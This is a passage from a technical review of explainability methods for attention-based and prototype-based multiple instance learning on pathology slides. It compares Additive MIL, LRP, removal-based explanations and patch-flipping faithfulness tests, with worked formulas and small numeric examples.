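Work on prototypes for slides continues. *ProtoGTX* (2026), for example, combines them with a graph transformer. The two papers on the prototype-distance classifier don't include the obvious experiment, which is to embed patches with a current network, measure minimum distances in that space and compare the result with attention pooling on the same embeddings.

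### Which instance, in which direction, resembling what

An attention map shows which patches had the most weight, but not whether they counted for or against the label, or why. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) adds that differences in stain or scanner can influence the weights, and that a patch with a high weight did not necessarily cause the prediction.

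*Additive MIL* provides the missing direction by changing the order of two operations. Ordinary attention pooling averages the embeddings and then applies a classifier g. The additive version applies g to each weighted embedding and then adds up the results:

$$z_{\text{attention}} = g\Big(\sum_k a_k h_k\Big) , \qquad z_{\text{additive}} = \sum_k g(a_k h_k) .$$

Each patch's contribution is then exactly g(a_k h_k), which can be positive or negative. If g is linear, the two formulas are the same apart from the intercept, so a user can already get exact contributions from an ordinary attention model. The change matters when g is a neural network. The additive version then can no longer use combinations of patches in g, although patches still affect one another through the attention weights.

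*Additive MIL* reports that this doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy, but later results are mixed. In the table above, the additive model scores lower than attention pooling on Camelyon16 and slightly higher on PANDA. Baručić and Kybic (2025), in *Multiple Instance Learning: Attention to Instance Classification*, could not reproduce the additive model's reported advantage over attention pooling. On Camelyon16 they measured an AUC of 0.810 for the additive model and 0.877 for attention, though the additive results varied a lot between runs.

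In *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, Early and colleagues (2022) proposed several post-hoc methods that work with any bag classifier. "Single" gives the model a bag containing only one instance and records the output. "One removed" deletes the instance from the full bag and records the change in output. MILLI deletes many different groups of instances, which can reveal instances that matter only in combination. They report that their methods identified the important instances up to 30% more accurately than the explanations built into existing bag models.

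The amount of computation rises quickly with bag size. Without a shortcut for the particular model, the first two methods have to run it 8,871 times for an average Camelyon16 slide. MILLI's computation grows with the square of the number of instances, which is about 79 million for the same slide. *xMIL* calls this practically infeasible for tissue slides and proposes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead. LRP starts with the model's output and works backward, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every patch has a share. The shares can be positive or negative, and they add up to the output.

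LRP treats attention weights as constants. If the classifier on top is linear, patch k's share is a_k γ^⊤h_k, the same formula as in the invented three-patch bag at the beginning. So LRP adds nothing for the simplest attention model, but it gives comparable shares for transformers, which have no such formula.

One example in the paper shows why it is useful to distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The model wrongly classified a slide from a patient whose tumour was infected with human papillomavirus as uninfected. LRP showed evidence for infection at the edge of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist found many immune cells at the edge, a known indicator of infection. The attention map didn't distinguish the two regions.

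The methods differ in which parts of an explanation they can supply:

| Method | Direction of the evidence | What the instance resembles | Adds up to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distances to prototypes | Yes, relative to a stated reference | Yes, if people recognise the prototype | Yes |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Additive model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single | Not directly | No | No |
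| One removed | Yes | No | No |
| LRP | Yes | No | Yes |

All of them can identify an instance. "Single" doesn't directly give a direction, for or against the label, because its output has no natural zero. A probability of 0.3 for one patch might be strong evidence against the label or the model's usual output for an uninformative patch. The first row assumes raw distances or fixed scaling, since per-bag normalisation can reverse the direction.

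Only the prototypes give any information about why an instance mattered, which is their main advantage. They don't explain how evidence from different regions combines, except that the terms are added. Luo and colleagues address this question for other models by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches rules that a person can read.

### How attention weakens the coefficients

ProtoMIL uses prototypes to show what a patch resembles and attention to show where it is. However, the attention weights depend on the same similarities as the score, so the simple interpretation of the coefficients no longer holds.

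Suppose a slide has two patches and the model has two prototypes, both with a coefficient of +1 for malignancy. To keep the calculation short, let the attention network's raw score for a patch equal its similarity to the first prototype:

| | Similarities of patch A | Similarities of patch B | Attention weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 |
| After | (0, 4) | (1, 0) | 0.27, 0.73 | 1.81 |

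Patch B now looks more like a prototype that counts toward malignancy, and nothing else about the patches has changed. The malignancy score falls anyway, because attention shifts from A to B, and A was stronger evidence.

The general formula shows when this happens. If g_k is patch k's own score and r_k is its raw attention score, the effect of a small increase in its similarity to prototype d is

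$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_{kd}} = a_k \left[ \gamma_d + (g_k - z)\, \frac{\partial r_k}{\partial s_{kd}} \right] ,$$

leaving out the intercept. The first term is the usual interpretation of the coefficient γ_d. The second is the effect of shifting attention. It is negative when the patch's own score is below the slide's score and the similarity attracts attention, and it can be larger than the first.

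If the model used maximum similarity instead of attention, making a patch more like a prototype could only raise that prototype's similarity or leave it the same. If the prototype had a positive coefficient, the score could then never fall. The concept model of Sun and colleagues is less prone to this problem than a model with a neural network on top, because its contributions add up exactly to its score. But its attention weights also depend on the concepts, so changing one concept in a patch can change the contributions of all the others.

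### Testing explanations by removing instances

If an explanation ranks the patches of a slide faithfully, removing the highest-ranked patches should lower the model's score quickly, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should not. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues test this with a method they call patch flipping. They remove patches in both orders, record the model's output after each step, and measure the area between the two curves. A larger area means a more faithful ranking.

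The bag of three patches shows how this works. Its score was 0.37, with attention weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for A, B and C. The table gives the score after one removal and after two:

| Ranking | Highest removed first | Lowest removed first | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By attention weight (A, B, C) | 1.00, −5.00 | 0.97, 0.10 | 2.5 |
| By share of the score (B, A, C) | −0.54, −5.00 | 0.97, 4.00 | 5.3 |

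The attention ranking goes wrong at the first step, since removing A raises the score. The ranking by share has about twice the gap.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues applied the test to six explanation methods on ten collections of slides. The models used attention, transformers or Mamba, a network that processes the patches in sequence. The patch embeddings came from two current networks, UNI2 and Virchow2. The tasks included classification, regression and survival prediction.

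Attention maps were unfaithful in almost all cases. "Single", LRP and integrated gradients consistently did better. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to an input along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The best method depended mainly on the model type and the task. LRP also did best in an earlier test on four collections in *xMIL*, with the largest advantage for transformers that predict biomarkers.

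The success of "single" is surprising, since *xMIL*, by some of the same researchers, had criticised it for ignoring both context and direction. But patch flipping uses only the order of the patches, so a method can do well even if its zero point has no meaning. In the three-patch example, "single" ranks the patches B, A, C, the same order as their shares. The test may also slightly favour "single", because only a few patches remain near the end, and the model's output for such a small bag is close to what "single" measures.

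More generally, a slide reduced from thousands of patches to a handful is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the measured change may come from the input being unusual. Comparing methods on the same model reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Baručić and Kybic compared instance scores with pathologists' marks on Camelyon16, measuring how well each model's scores separated tumour patches from normal ones. Attention pooling had an AUC of 0.888 and the additive model 0.779. A network that pools instance scores directly reached 0.906, although it classified whole slides less well than attention pooling. These AUCs measure how well the scores locate tumours, which is different from how faithfully they explain a model's prediction. If a model relied on ink, a faithful explanation would highlight the ink and have a low AUC.

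Even a perfect result on patch flipping could show only that a patch mattered, not that it mattered because it resembled a tumour. To test the prototypes, researchers need the edited patches and blind naming tests described earlier.

### Why ProtoMIL's interpretability ratings are not a test

Rymarczyk and colleagues include a column for interpretability in their results tables, next to accuracy and AUC. ProtoMIL gets three plus signs, attention pooling gets two, TransMIL and CLAM get one, and averaging the instance scores gets a minus.

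The ratings for explanations are the ProtoMIL researchers' own, based on the kind of output each method produces. Attention pooling gets a rating of two because it identifies important instances. TransMIL gets a lower rating because its extra operations make the explanation harder to analyse. ProtoMIL gets the highest rating because it can explain both single predictions and the model as a whole. No users took part in the rating, and nobody tested the explanations by removing a patch to see whether the prediction changed.

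The ratings can therefore be wrong about faithfulness. Averaging instance scores gets a minus for supposedly losing information about which instances are important, even though its output is a sum to which each instance contributes exactly its score divided by the number of instances. Attention maps get two plus signs, although they later failed almost every patch-flipping test. The column is a reasonable summary of what each method displays, but it can't show that ProtoMIL's explanations are better.

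### Removal tests for the prototype-distance classifier

The papers on the prototype-distance classifier contain no removal test either, but one would be cheap. For each prototype, the program only needs to store the distance to the nearest instance, φ_d, and to the second nearest, φ_d^(2). With raw distances, deleting instance x_k changes the score by exactly

$$\Delta z = \sum_{d:\ x_k \text{ nearest to } p_d} \beta_d \left( \varphi_d^{(2)} - \varphi_d \right) .$$

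In bag A, deleting (0, 1) raises the distance to p_1 from 1 to 5.83. Multiplying this increase by the coefficient of −1 gives the change of −4.83 found earlier. With ten prototypes and 8,871 patches, at least 8,861 patches have no effect when deleted one at a time, and the program can identify them without running the model again.

This gives the classifier an exact "one removed" explanation for every instance. Attention pooling followed by a linear classifier gives the same kind of explanation with equally little computation. Deleting patch k only rescales the other attention weights, so the new score is (z − a_k g_k)/(1 − a_k), where z is the original bag score, a_k is the patch's attention weight, g_k is the patch's own score, and the intercept is left out. A transformer must run again after each deletion because the patches influence one another.

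With minimum distances, two identical tumour patches still each appear irrelevant, because deleting one leaves the minimum unchanged. To find such duplicates, the program can delete all patches within a chosen distance of a prototype and recalculate the minimum from the rest. If the distances are normalised per bag, the formula for Δz no longer holds, and the program has to normalise again after each deletion.
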